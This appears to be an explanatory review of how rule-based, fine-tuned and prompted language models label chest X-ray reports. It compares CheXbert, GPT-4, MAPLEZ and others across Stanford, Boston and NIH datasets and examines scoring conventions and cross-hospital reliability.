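# Fine-tuned and prompted language models for labelling radiology reports: reliability across hospitals and languages

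## How a radiology report becomes a set of labels, and what changes between hospitals

A radiology report is the text in which a radiologist records what an imaging examination shows. Nearly all of it is free prose, which is hard to use in a database. A report labeller turns that prose into data by giving each item on a fixed list a status, such as present, absent or uncertain. Researchers call these items findings, and examples include a pleural effusion or a pacemaker. The taxonomy is the list together with the rules for when each finding counts as present.

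Early labellers for chest X-ray reports used hand-written rules. Later ones used neural networks trained on labelled reports, and hospitals can now also prompt a general language model with written instructions. Whatever the method, developers usually tune it on reports from one hospital, and other people then use it at another, where radiologists may phrase things differently, see different patients or write in another language.

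### What is in a report, and who wants the labels

The chest X-ray is the most common imaging examination in the world. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes how radiologists at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston produce their reports. The radiologist has a short note on the patient's condition and the reason for the examination, can compare the new images with earlier ones, and dictates the report into voice-recognition software. Most of the text is in titled sections. The "indication" gives the reason for the X-ray, the "comparison" identifies any earlier image, the "findings" describe the new image, and the "impression" summarizes the most important points in a few lines.

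Many reports depart from this layout. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) found an impression section in 83.2% of the 227,835 Boston reports, according to their companion paper, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*. For another 12.2% they used the findings section instead, and for 4.6% a passage with neither heading. The best-known rule-based labeller was designed to read only the impression, so a rib fracture mentioned only under "findings" would produce no label.

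The demand for labels came first from people training image models, who need a very large number of X-rays, each labelled with what it shows. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, pointed out that crowd workers without medical training cannot supply these labels, so they extracted them from existing reports for 108,948 images. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ChestPheNoT*, list cohort selection, disease registries, quality audit and clinical analytics as further uses. A researcher who wants to find every patient with a pneumothorax from the last ten years, or a manager who wants to know how often reports mention a misplaced tube, needs the same table of findings.

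Strictly, such a label describes the report, not the patient. Radiologists overlook some findings and leave out others that everyone on the ward already knows. To address this gap, *VisualCheXbert* (2021) presents a labeller that uses the report's text to predict the labels a radiologist would give to the image. The labellers discussed below have the simpler task of recording what the radiologist wrote.

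### One report, labelled by rule

Many later studies use the taxonomy from *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) or a close variant. Irvin and colleagues had a radiologist review 1,000 reports from Stanford Hospital and chose 14 labels. Twelve are abnormalities: enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened heart-and-vessel shadow), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), lung lesion, lung opacity, edema, consolidation, pneumonia, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), pneumothorax (air between lung and chest wall), pleural effusion (fluid in the same space), "pleural other" and fracture. The other two are support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, and "no finding". Unlike the other abnormalities, pneumonia is a diagnosis that a doctor makes from the whole patient, but Irvin and colleagues included it to label images that suggest infection as the main cause.

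Here is a short invented report.

> Indication: cough and fever. Comparison: chest X-ray one week earlier.
> Impression: Small left pleural effusion. New patchy opacity at the right lung base. Cannot exclude pneumonia. No pneumothorax. Heart size is stable.

The CheXpert labeller works in three stages. It first searches the impression for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled. Here it would find "pleural effusion", "opacity", "pneumonia", "pneumothorax" and "heart size", which counts as a mention of cardiomegaly.

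Next the program classifies each mention. It parses the grammar of the sentence, then applies a set of rules for hedges, a set for negation, and a second set for hedges, in that order. A mention that matches none of these rules counts as positive, so the effusion and the opacity are labelled present. "No pneumothorax" matches a negation rule, so pneumothorax is labelled absent. The order matters for "cannot exclude pneumonia", because one of the negation rules treats "exclude" followed by a finding as a denial. If that rule ran first, the program would label pneumonia absent, which is nearly the opposite of what the radiologist meant. Instead, an earlier hedge rule matches the phrase, and the program labels pneumonia uncertain.

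The sentence about the heart is ambiguous. A stable heart may have stayed normal or stayed enlarged, and a reader can't tell which without last week's report. Irvin and colleagues use this phrase as their example of inherent ambiguity, and under their rules cardiomegaly is labelled uncertain.

The last stage combines all mentions of a finding into one label. The finding is present if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and absent if all are negative. If the radiologist had added "no right pleural effusion", pleural effusion would still be labelled present because of the left side. In the invented report, two findings are labelled present (pleural effusion, lung opacity), two uncertain (pneumonia, cardiomegaly) and one absent (pneumothorax). Eight entries stay blank because the report doesn't mention them. "No finding" also stays blank, since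 it applies only when no abnormality is present or uncertain.

Blank and absent are different statuses, but many users merge them. Dorfner, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Is Open-Source There Yet?* with the training of image models in mind. For their main comparison, they also changed "maybe" to "yes". Under this scheme, the patient in the example is labelled as having pneumonia and an enlarged heart.

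### Scoring a labeller

Researchers grade a labeller by comparing its output with gold labels, which human experts have assigned or checked. Precision (P) is the share of the labeller's positive calls that are right. Recall (R) is the share of the true cases that it finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either one is low.

Suppose that 100 reports have gold labels for two findings.

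| Finding | Truly present | Marked present | Marked correctly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 40 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pneumothorax | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

There are several ways to summarise these results in one number. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions before computing the score. The labeller made 45 calls, 39 of them correct, and there were 50 true cases to find, so micro-F1 is 0.82. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.65. Weighted F1 averages them in proportion to the number of true cases, 40 to 10, and gives 0.80. A labeller can therefore have a micro-F1 of 0.82 while missing seven out of ten pneumothoraces. Macro-F1 shows the weak finding more clearly, but it varies widely when a rare finding has only a handful of cases in the test set.

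Published papers also differ in how they calculate and average F1. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) use a "weighted-F1". For each finding, they compute one F1 for spotting positives, one for negatives and one for uncertain mentions, then average the three, weighted by how often each status occurs. They then take an unweighted average over the 14 entries. Yu and colleagues report a micro-F1 for "present" alone and, separately, a macro-F1 over present, absent and uncertain.

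The way F1 is averaged can affect a score more than the choice of labeller does. On a set of 687 Boston reports, Smit and colleagues obtained an F1 of 0.798 for their model and 0.743 for the CheXpert rules. Abdullah and Kim (2025), in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, ran the same two labellers on the same reports and got 0.905 and 0.886, which suggests that they computed the average differently. Therefore, only comparisons of F1 scores within a single paper carry much weight.

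### Rules, encoders and generative models

The CheXpert rules work well on reports like the ones their developers used. On 1,000 Stanford reports from patients not included in development, Irvin and colleagues measured a micro-F1 of 0.969 for detecting mentions of findings, 0.952 for negation and 0.848 for uncertainty. The rules handle expressions of uncertainty less well at other hospitals, because each new phrasing needs a new rule. The F1 for uncertain pneumonia was 0.817 at Stanford, but Johnson and colleagues measured 0.473 on 62 cases in Boston.

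CheXbert, Smit and colleagues' model, learns from examples instead. It uses BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights. BERT is an encoder, a network that reads a whole text at once and condenses it into a list of numbers. From these numbers, 14 small classifiers, one per entry in the taxonomy, each pick one of the four statuses (for "no finding", one of two). The model can output only these labels, and it needs further training to label a fifteenth finding.

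Training a network of this kind takes many labelled reports, and radiologists' time is expensive. Smit and colleagues therefore first ran the CheXpert rules over 190,460 Stanford reports and trained the network to reproduce the resulting labels, which are called silver labels because another program made them. They then fine-tuned the network, meaning that they continued to adjust its weights, on the 1,000 Stanford reports that radiologists had labelled by hand. To enlarge that small set, they used back-translation, in which a program translated each report into German and back into English to produce a second version in different words. For example, "left clavicle" became "left collarbone". The process also introduced errors, such as changing "chest" to "breast", and a physician who checked 100 of the pairs judged that 14 had lost or changed their meaning in a major way.

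On the 687 Boston reports, the network scored a weighted F1 of 0.705 when trained on the radiologists' labels alone. Trained on the rule-made labels alone, it scored 0.755, slightly better than the rules themselves. Using both sets of labels gave 0.775, and adding back-translation raised that to 0.795 despite its errors. Starting from BlueBERT, a version of BERT already trained on medical text, brought the final score to 0.798 (95% confidence interval 0.775 to 0.816), which is 0.055 above the rules. The reference labels came from one radiologist, and another radiologist scored 0.805 against them, so CheXbert agreed with the reference radiologist about as well as a colleague did.

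Scores vary widely around the average, from 0.940 for atelectasis and 0.928 for pneumothorax down to 0.534 for "pleural other". Much of CheXbert's gain over the rules came from handling the reports' phrasing better. For example, it treated "interval removal of PICC lines" as meaning that the catheters were gone, whereas the rules matched "PICC lines" and marked a device as present.

Later papers are imprecise about which hospital's reports trained CheXbert and which hospital's tested it. All the labelled training reports came from Stanford, and all the reports in the published test came from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The 0.798 is therefore an out-of-distribution score, meaning that the test reports came from a different source than the training reports. The appendix also gives a score of 0.912 on held-out Stanford reports and their back-translations. That score is somewhat inflated,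 because Smit and colleagues used the same reports to choose which version of the model to keep.

Yu and colleagues call the Boston test set "in-distribution". That is true for their own model, which they trained on Boston reports, but not for CheXbert, which they score on the same set and which was trained on reports from another hospital. Abdullah and Kim make the opposite mistake and call the Boston data "external", although they fine-tuned their model on it. Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, write that CheXbert extracted findings from CheXpert reports, which describes its training data but omits its test data. The similarly named VisualCheXbert did learn from Boston reports. CheXbert had no Boston labels to learn from, but it started from the weights of BlueBERT, whose pretraining text included notes from MIMIC-III, a database of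 intensive-care records from the same Boston hospital. Smit and colleagues wanted tests at more institutions, and later tests used reports from Massachusetts General Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

Generative language models, the kind behind chatbots, write their answer word by word. For labelling, the user asks for a structured list of findings with the status of each. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives instructions, a template for the answer and the report, but no worked examples. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of labelled reports to the prompt. Dorfner and colleagues used two examples for one dataset and four for another, chosen at random on the condition that every finding was positive at least once. Neither method changes the model's weights, so switching to a new taxonomy only requires a new prompt. However, the output is harder to control. Some of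 the models in that study answered "Possible" or "Suspect", which the template did not allow.

A generative model can also be fine-tuned. Abdullah and Kim trained one with 464 million weights on examples that each contained an instruction, a report and the correct labels, adjusting the weights after each batch to make the correct labels more probable. They favour such models partly because BERT takes in at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). This argument is weak for chest X-rays. Smit and colleagues found three impressions over the limit among 190,460, and a sample of 2,238 Boston reports averaged about 145 words.

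Adjusting every weight of a larger model takes a lot of memory, and low-rank adapters are the usual way to reduce it. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training changes only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 16 together hold about 131,000, less than 1% of that. *MOSAIC* (Schiavone, Fraccaro and colleagues, 2025) combined adapters with a compressed 4-bit copy of the model, and could fine-tune models of up to 12 billion weights on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. A hospital can therefore fine-tune a model on its own premises, without sending reports to an outside company.

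### The datasets

Six collections of reports account for much of the evidence on how labellers travel.

| Dataset | Source of the reports | Language | Findings | Statuses labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | English | 14 | present, absent, uncertain |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston, 2011–2016 | English | 14 | present, absent, uncertain |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda, from 1992 | English | 14 (at first 8) | present |
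| PadChest-GR | a hospital in Spain | Spanish and English | 49 | present |
| CASIA-CXR | French-language reports | French | 5 | present |
| DanskCXR | hospitals and clinics in Denmark | Danish | 48 | present, absent |

The entries for PadChest-GR, CASIA-CXR and DanskCXR describe the versions that Schiavone and colleagues used. For DanskCXR, which is private, they tested only the 14 most frequent findings. The American collections are huge, but few of their reports have gold labels: 1,000 at Stanford and 687 in Boston. The Spanish parent dataset, described in *PadChest* (2019), has many more, with nearly 27,000 studies that physicians labelled by hand.

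### Five things that can change

When a labeller is used in a new setting, the reports can differ from the old ones in wording and format, case mix, taxonomy, language and time. Usually several of these change at once. Moving a labeller from Boston to Denmark means a new language, shorter reports, different patients and a different list of findings, and a single score cannot show the effect of each change.

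Wording and format differ even between hospitals that share a language. One radiologist might write "cardiomegaly" and another "the heart is mildly enlarged". The CheXpert rules missed a phrase of the second kind because their list had "heart size" and "the heart" but not "heart" by itself. Some departments use a template that covers the anatomy part by part. The sample report in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) has entries for devices, airways, lungs, heart and bones, even where nothing is wrong, while another radiologist might have mentioned only the abnormalities. Schiavone and colleagues give an average length of 760 characters for the Boston reports and 115 for the Spanish texts in PadChest-GR. The Spanish texts are short partly because *PadChest-GR* (2024) instructed GPT-4 to break each report into phrases about single findings and drop speculation such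 as "highly suggestive of pneumonia". Many of the hedges that give labellers trouble will therefore be gone before labelling.

Case mix means which conditions patients have and how common each one is. In the Stanford collection, 40.3% of studies are labelled positive for pleural effusion, 56.4% for support devices and 8.9% as "no finding", compared with 23.3%, 28.8% and 33.0% in the Boston collection. Rule-based programs produced the labels, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are far too large for labelling errors to explain. Test sets can also have their own case mix. Johnson and colleagues chose the 687 Boston reports so that every abnormality would be represented, which makes abnormalities more common in the test set than at the hospital.

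Taxonomies differ in the findings they list and in their rules for labelling them. The original NIH list has infiltration, mass and nodule, where CheXpert has lung opacity and lung lesion. Wang and colleagues discarded uncertain mentions. Under the prompt that Schiavone and colleagues wrote for CASIA-CXR, a finding counts as mentioned "even with uncertainty", and a statement that the cardiac contours are stable is one example of a mention. The three sets of rules soon give different labels when applied by hand to the invented report.

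| Sentence in the report | CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | CASIA-CXR prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion. | present | present | present |
| New patchy opacity at the right lung base. | present | no such category | no such category |
| Cannot exclude pneumonia. | uncertain | no label | present |
| No pneumothorax. | absent | no label | absent or not mentioned |
| Heart size is stable. | uncertain | no label | present |

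The prompt in *Interpreting Chest X-rays Like a Radiologist* (2025) labels "remains unchanged" as "absolutely present". A labeller that has learned one labelling convention perfectly will make errors under another, even if it reads the reports correctly. Researchers can reduce the mismatch by merging categories. To score their model on NIH reports, Yu and colleagues merged pneumonia into consolidation and lung opacity, and counted mentions of stability as uncertain.

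Language is the most obvious change. A rule that looks for "no" before "pleural effusion" won't match the Spanish "sin derrame pleural", and a phrase list compiled at Stanford won't include the Danish hedge "kan ikke udelukkes" (cannot be excluded). Generative models have usually been trained on some Spanish, French and Danish, though much less than English. PadChest-GR contains the same reports in Spanish and in English translation, so a researcher can change the language while keeping the patients and the taxonomy fixed.

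A hospital's reports can change over time even if its labeller stays the same. Johnson and colleagues note that the Boston templates drifted over the years and that radiologists could override them. New diseases also bring new vocabulary, and the Stanford and Boston collections both end before COVID-19. Drift is hard to study in the public Boston files because Johnson and colleagues protected privacy by shifting each patient's dates by a random amount, into the years after 2100. The labeller can change too. Dorfner and colleagues warn that companies update the models they sell through online services and may withdraw old versions, so a prompt tested one year may run on a different model the next.

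## CheXbert against prompted models at Massachusetts General Hospital and the NIH

In 2024 two research groups compared CheXbert with general models that they had prompted but not trained. Matsuo and colleagues still describe CheXbert as a benchmark for report labelling in their 2026 review. The groups disagreed about whether a simple prompt is enough for a general model to outperform CheXbert. The general models they tested, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old, so the rankings are out of date. The reasons for the disagreement are still relevant because they have more to do with the reports, the findings and the scoring than with the models.

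### Nine labellers at two Boston hospitals

Dorfner and colleagues tested nine labellers: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, five models with downloadable weights, CheXbert and the CheXpert rules. One test set held 450 reports from MIMIC-CXR, the Beth Israel Deaconess collection. For these reports, they took physician-checked labels for four findings from an existing dataset, ImaGenome. The other set held 500 reports from Massachusetts General Hospital, also in Boston, written between July 2019 and July 2021. Two fourth-year medical students independently labelled these for 13 findings (the CheXpert list without "no finding"), and a radiologist settled their disagreements.

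Neither hospital was home to CheXbert, whose labelled training reports came from Stanford. Every general model received the same prompts. The few-shot examples came from 50 Beth Israel reports and 40 Massachusetts General reports that Dorfner and colleagues had set aside. These are the micro-F1 scores, with "maybe" counted as "yes":

| Labeller | Beth Israel, zero-shot | Beth Israel, few-shot | Mass. General, zero-shot | Mass. General, few-shot |
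|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.975 | 0.984 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.956 | 0.966 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.950 | 0.965 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 0.943 | 0.961 | 0.952 | 0.965 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.944 | 0.963 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.946 | 0.961 | 0.908 | 0.956 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.905 | 0.956 |
| CheXbert (no prompt) | 0.959 | | 0.885 | |
| CheXpert rules (no prompt) | 0.931 | | 0.861 | |

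GPT-4, prompted without examples, scored 0.975 at both hospitals, while CheXbert scored 0.959 at one and 0.885 at the other. At Massachusetts General, every prompted model beat CheXbert, including Mistral 7B, which has only 7 billion weights. At Beth Israel, only GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B beat CheXbert when prompted without examples, which doesn't support Dorfner and colleagues' conclusion that open general models "consistently outperform" it. The preprint also gives Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B identical scores on all four Beth Israel findings under both prompts, which looks like a copying error.

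Adding four example reports helped the weaker models most at Massachusetts General. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B each gained about five percentage points, and GPT-4 gained nothing. A majority vote among Llama 2 70B, Qwen1.5 and Mixtral scored 0.971, close to GPT-4. The effect of the examples varied by finding. Llama 2 13B rose from 0.473 to 0.876 on consolidation but fell from 0.475 to 0.342 on "pleural other", and GPT-4 fell from 0.946 to 0.891 on cardiomegaly. The examples came from the hospital under test, so the few-shot scores are for models slightly adapted to that hospital.

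The study appeared in *Radiology* in October 2024 as *Comparing Commercial and Open-Source Large Language Models for Labeling Chest Radiograph Reports*. Its abstract gives the same GPT-4 scores, rounded to two decimals, and lists the three-model vote as the best open labeller at Massachusetts General. GPT-4's lead over that vote was statistically significant with the zero-shot prompt (P < .001) but not with the few-shot prompt (P > .99). The abstract describes the Massachusetts General reports as randomly selected, but in the preprint Dorfner and colleagues say they oversampled rare findings. The CheXbert scores quoted here are from the preprint.

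### Where CheXbert made its errors

The micro-F1 in this study differs from the usual one, which pools only positive calls and true cases. The usual micro-F1 is a weighted average of the scores for the individual findings, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Llama 2 70B has a micro-F1 of 0.972 at Beth Israel, but its highest score there on any single finding is 0.956. Dorfner and colleagues almost certainly pooled the "no" decisions too, which makes micro-F1 the same as accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right. AuntMinnie's news report on the study, *How do open-source LLMs compare with GPT-4 on x-ray reports?*, calls the figures "accuracy scores".

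Most findings are absent from most reports, so accuracy is high for any labeller. A program that always answered "no" would score 0.824 at Beth Israel and 0.836 at Massachusetts General, not far below CheXbert's 0.885. Estimated from the case counts and the scores for each finding, the micro-F1 over the positives alone at Massachusetts General is roughly 0.73 for CheXbert and 0.92 for GPT-4. The gap between the two labellers is therefore larger than it appears from the published averages.

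CheXbert's errors are concentrated in a few findings. An accuracy of 0.885 over 6,500 decisions means about 750 errors, and more than 500 of them involve three findings: cardiomegaly (F1 0.424), support devices (0.570) and enlarged cardiomediastinum (0.370). Nearly all the errors on these three must be false positives, because the findings had only about 250 true cases between them and many more missed cases would not fit the published scores. On the other ten findings, CheXbert's accuracy works out at about 0.96, the same as at Beth Israel.

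Some errors probably count twice, because Dorfner and colleagues applied CheXpert's hierarchy, under which any report positive for cardiomegaly is automatically positive for enlarged cardiomediastinum. A report wrongly labelled positive for cardiomegaly then produces two false positives.

The preprint doesn't explain why CheXbert did so badly on the heart and on devices. One guess is that the hospital's template had headings for devices, heart and mediastinum, and that CheXbert treated a heading as a mention of a finding and missed the "none" or "normal" after it. The convention of labelling stable hearts uncertain could also have contributed, because the scoring counted uncertain labels as present. But the CheXpert rules use the same convention and scored 0.758 on cardiomegaly, so it is unlikely to be the main cause.

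Dorfner and colleagues did not score the three troublesome findings at Beth Israel, so a fairer comparison of the hospitals uses only the four findings common to both sets. The next table gives zero-shot results for GPT-4, and the positives include "maybe" labels.

| Finding | Positives, Beth Israel | CheXbert | GPT-4 | Positives, Mass. General | CheXbert | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 140 | 0.964 | 0.982 | 136 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
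| Pleural effusion | 98 | 0.912 | 0.935 | 96 | 0.891 | 0.990 |
| Pneumonia | 69 | 0.759 | 0.777 | 84 | 0.870 | 0.923 |
| Pneumothorax | 9 | 0.783 | 0.941 | 19 | 0.773 | 1.000 |
| Average F1 | | 0.854 | 0.909 | | 0.878 | 0.973 |

CheXbert did slightly better on these findings at Massachusetts General than at Beth Israel, so its apparent drop between the hospitals comes largely from the longer list of findings. Because we don't know how it would have labelled hearts and devices in the same Beth Israel reports, the experiment can't separate a hospital effect from findings that are hard for CheXbert everywhere.

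GPT-4 still leads on average in both sets, but more than half of its lead comes from pneumothorax, which had very few positive reports. GPT-4's improvement from 0.909 to 0.973 may also partly reflect a change in the answer format. At Beth Israel the template allowed only "yes" and "no", and Dorfner and colleagues converted every other answer to "no". Qwen1.5 answered "Possible" for pneumonia 30 times and scored 0.500 on that finding. At Massachusetts General, where the template allowed "maybe" and this was later converted to "yes", Qwen1.5 scored 0.875. Of the 84 positive pneumonia labels there, 59 were "maybe", so converting "maybe" to "no" would have caused many errors.

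Dorfner and colleagues also scored "yes", "maybe" and "no" as three separate statuses at Massachusetts General, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Few-shot GPT-4 averaged 0.856 and CheXbert 0.663. Very poor scores on a few findings lowered CheXbert's average, but it had the best kappa of any labeller on atelectasis, 0.925 against GPT-4's 0.849.

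The prompted models also did poorly on some findings. With no examples, Llama 2 70B scored 0.513 on consolidation and 0.587 on "pleural other", compared with 0.729 and 0.889 for CheXbert. Dorfner and colleagues suspect that the prompt defined these categories too briefly, since radiologists often describe such findings without using the label's name. They suggest longer and more explicit prompts.

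### A prompt built as a decision tree

Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers (2024), in *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models*, tried a much more elaborate prompt. Their labeller, MAPLEZ, uses SOLAR-0-70b, a version of Llama 2 70B further trained to follow instructions. The group, at the NIH Clinical Center, wanted a model that could run on local computers to protect privacy.

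The prompt was developed on 100 hand-labelled NIH reports. The model answered more precisely when asked about one finding at a time. Letting it reason at length before each answer was too slow for the 227,827 reports in MIMIC-CXR, so most answers were limited to about four tokens. The resulting prompt is a decision tree in which each answer determines the next question.

The first question is whether the radiologist observed possible evidence of the finding, and the model may answer only "Yes" or "No". Further questions cover whether the radiologist called the finding stable, whether it might be present, whether the radiologist described it as normal, and whether the report states that it is absent. For example, given "No pneumothorax", the model should answer "No" to the first question and "Yes" to the last. The tree ends in one of five statuses: present, absent, uncertain, not mentioned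 or stable. CheXpert merges stable with uncertain, but MAPLEZ keeps them separate because a radiologist who calls a finding stable may have had no doubt about it.

The tree then repeats for the next finding until all 13 are covered. It can also extract a finding's location, its severity and an estimated probability that it is present. Labelling about 350,000 reports took 15 days on 22 data-centre graphics cards, or roughly 40 seconds per report on a pair of cards. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues expected newer software to make the labelling more than 20 times faster.

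Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues added synonyms and subtypes from the CheXpert rules to some of the questions, trying different selections on their development reports. They also tested a plain version, MAPLEZ-Generic, which asks about "consolidation" where the full version asks about "consolidation or infiltrate".

### From Beth Israel to the NIH

An image-analysis researcher, supervised by a radiologist, labelled 350 reports from MIMIC-CXR and 200 from the NIH for the test set. The comparison included CheXbert, the CheXpert rules and two simpler prompts. One prompt was a reimplementation of Dorfner and colleagues' prompt, and the other came from the NIH group's earlier work with the Vicuna model. The NIH group ran the Vicuna prompt on SOLAR to make the comparison fair. The scoring counted "uncertain" as present and "stable" as absent.

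Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues scored only findings with more than ten positive cases. This left seven findings at each hospital, six of which were common to both. The table shows their aggregate F1 scores beside a plain average over the six common findings.

| Labeller | Aggregate F1, Beth Israel | Aggregate F1, NIH | Plain average, Beth Israel | Plain average, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 0.939 | 0.906 | 0.924 | 0.799 |
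| MAPLEZ | 0.936 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.882 |
| MAPLEZ-Generic | 0.922 | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.774 |
| Dorfner and colleagues' prompt, reimplemented | 0.903 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.807 |
| Vicuna prompt on SOLAR | 0.902 | 0.847 | 0.867 | 0.763 |
| CheXpert rules | 0.860 | 0.868 | 0.843 | 0.770 |

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues published the paper in *Medical Image Analysis* in November 2024, but these scores come from the revision they posted that August.

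CheXbert's aggregate score fell by about three points between the hospitals, and MAPLEZ's fell by about two. The difference between the two labellers was well within what chance could produce at both hospitals. CheXbert's plain average fell by more than twelve points, and MAPLEZ's by fewer than four.

The two averages differ because the aggregate gives more weight to scores with less statistical noise. At the NIH, lung opacity, with 122 positive reports, gets about 40% of the weight. Consolidation gets about 3%, so CheXbert's fall from 0.892 to 0.551 on it barely affects the aggregate. The weighting is a reasonable way to get a stable number, but the plain average is more informative for someone who wants to know whether each column of a label table is usable, and the individual scores are more informative still.

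CheXbert's NIH scores ranged from 0.981 for pneumothorax to 0.551 for consolidation, with 0.964 for atelectasis and 0.690 for cardiomegaly. MAPLEZ scored much higher on cardiomegaly (0.950) and consolidation (0.951), but lower on atelectasis (0.818). It found every case of atelectasis, but many false positives reduced its precision to 0.692.

### One synonym, and a prompt's home dataset

Most of MAPLEZ's advantage on consolidation came from the wording of the prompt. These are the NIH scores with and without the additions:

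| Finding | Words added to the plain name | F1 without | F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | infiltrate | 0.604 | 0.951 |
| Edema | congestive heart failure | 0.524 | 0.688 |
| Cardiomegaly | enlarged cardiac/heart contours | 0.833 | 0.950 |
| Pleural effusion | pleural fluid, hydrothorax, hydropneumothorax | 0.914 | 0.959 |
| Lung opacity | decreased lucency, scarring, infiltration and others | 0.895 | 0.923 |
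| Atelectasis | collapse of the lung | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| Pneumothorax | pneumomediastinum, hydropneumothorax | 0.929 | 0.881 |

The test set had 70 NIH reports positive for consolidation. CheXbert found 27 of them, MAPLEZ-Generic 32 and the full MAPLEZ 68. By far the most likely cause of the full version's gain is that its prompt added "infiltrate", an older, looser term for a patch of abnormally dense lung. The NIH's own list of findings includes "infiltration". The full prompt also changed "pneumonia" to "pneumonia (infection)", which may also have contributed, because Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues merged pneumonia into consolidation for scoring. At Beth Israel, the same change in wording raised the consolidation score only from 0.843 to 0.881.

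CheXbert's errors may come from a different labelling convention rather than from misreading the reports. MAPLEZ's wording for lung opacity also includes "infiltration", so a labeller that labels an infiltrate only as lung opacity can score well on that finding (CheXbert's F1 was 0.902) and still be marked wrong on consolidation. The same people wrote the MAPLEZ prompt and produced the gold labels, so the prompt and the labels could share a convention.

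A larger test makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues compared the labels with those of radiologists who had looked for pneumonia or consolidation in 7,186 NIH images. Adding the synonyms raised recall from 0.477 to 0.818, while precision fell slightly, from 0.563 to 0.516. These radiologists worked from the images and had no reason to favour any prompt's wording. So when an NIH report mentioned an infiltrate, another radiologist would often have marked consolidation on the image.

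Other synonyms made the labelling worse. Pneumomediastinum is air in the middle of the chest, a different condition from pneumothorax, and including it in the prompt widened the definition. Measured against radiologists' readings of 24,709 NIH images, the full prompt had a precision of 0.736 for pneumothorax, compared with 0.762 for the plain one, and recall hardly changed. Edema remained difficult even with its synonym. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues reviewed 20 errors on that finding and found that the model had missed "vascular congestion", confused an enlarged heart with edema, and mislabelled "interval resolution of edema". A few of the errors were in the gold labels.

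A zero-shot prompt can be fitted to a dataset even though it involves no training. People who develop a prompt look at its mistakes on a set of reports and rewrite it, which brings the vocabulary of those reports into the prompt. MAPLEZ's synonyms were chosen using 100 NIH reports. The NIH was therefore the prompt's home dataset, much as Stanford was CheXbert's, so the 0.951 for consolidation is not an out-of-distribution score.

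MAPLEZ's plain average was 0.007 below CheXbert's at Beth Israel and 0.083 above it at the NIH. Leaving out consolidation cuts the NIH lead to 0.019. The MAPLEZ paper's abstract reports a gain of 3.6 percentage points in macro-F1 over competing labellers. That figure is an average over 21 combinations of dataset and finding, including the tests against image readings. Two of the 21, both consolidation on NIH data, account for about 86% of the gain over CheXbert.

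MAPLEZ's plain average was lower on reports from the NIH, its home institution, than on those from Beth Israel. The same was true of every other labeller in the table, but their averages fell more, so MAPLEZ had a home advantage only in comparison with them.

A prompt can also work better on the model it was developed with than on others. Dorfner and colleagues wrote their prompts on GPT-4 and adapted them later, which they acknowledge may have favoured GPT-4. The NIH group chose SOLAR before refining its questions, and warns that a different model might need further prompt development.

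### The result that did not reproduce

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues "failed to reproduce" the finding that a simple prompt beats CheXbert. Their reimplementation of the prompt had an aggregate F1 of 0.903 at Beth Israel and 0.857 at the NIH, lower than CheXbert's at both sites.

The NIH group's reimplementation was not an exact repeat. Dorfner and colleagues used the chat version of Llama 2 70B, which has extra training in following instructions, because they thought it better suited to the task. The NIH group reports using the base version. It also had to change a setting that discourages repeated words, because the value of zero that Dorfner and colleagues report produced nonsense. The two set-ups clearly differed in some way, and this may have worsened the reimplemented prompt's results. But the simple Vicuna prompt ran on the same model as MAPLEZ and also scored below CheXbert on the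 aggregate at both hospitals, so a poor choice of model can't be the only reason.

The two studies also disagree less than they appear to. Dorfner and colleagues found that every prompted model beat CheXbert only at Massachusetts General, where CheXbert failed on cardiomegaly, support devices and enlarged cardiomediastinum. The NIH group had no reports from that hospital, and their comparison left out support devices and enlarged cardiomediastinum. The studies agree on cardiomegaly, for which the reimplemented prompt scored 0.878 at the NIH and CheXbert scored 0.690. CheXbert found 20 of the 21 positive reports but wrongly labelled 17 others as positive. The reimplemented prompt also had a slightly higher unweighted average than CheXbert over the six common findings at the NIH, 0.807 to 0.799.

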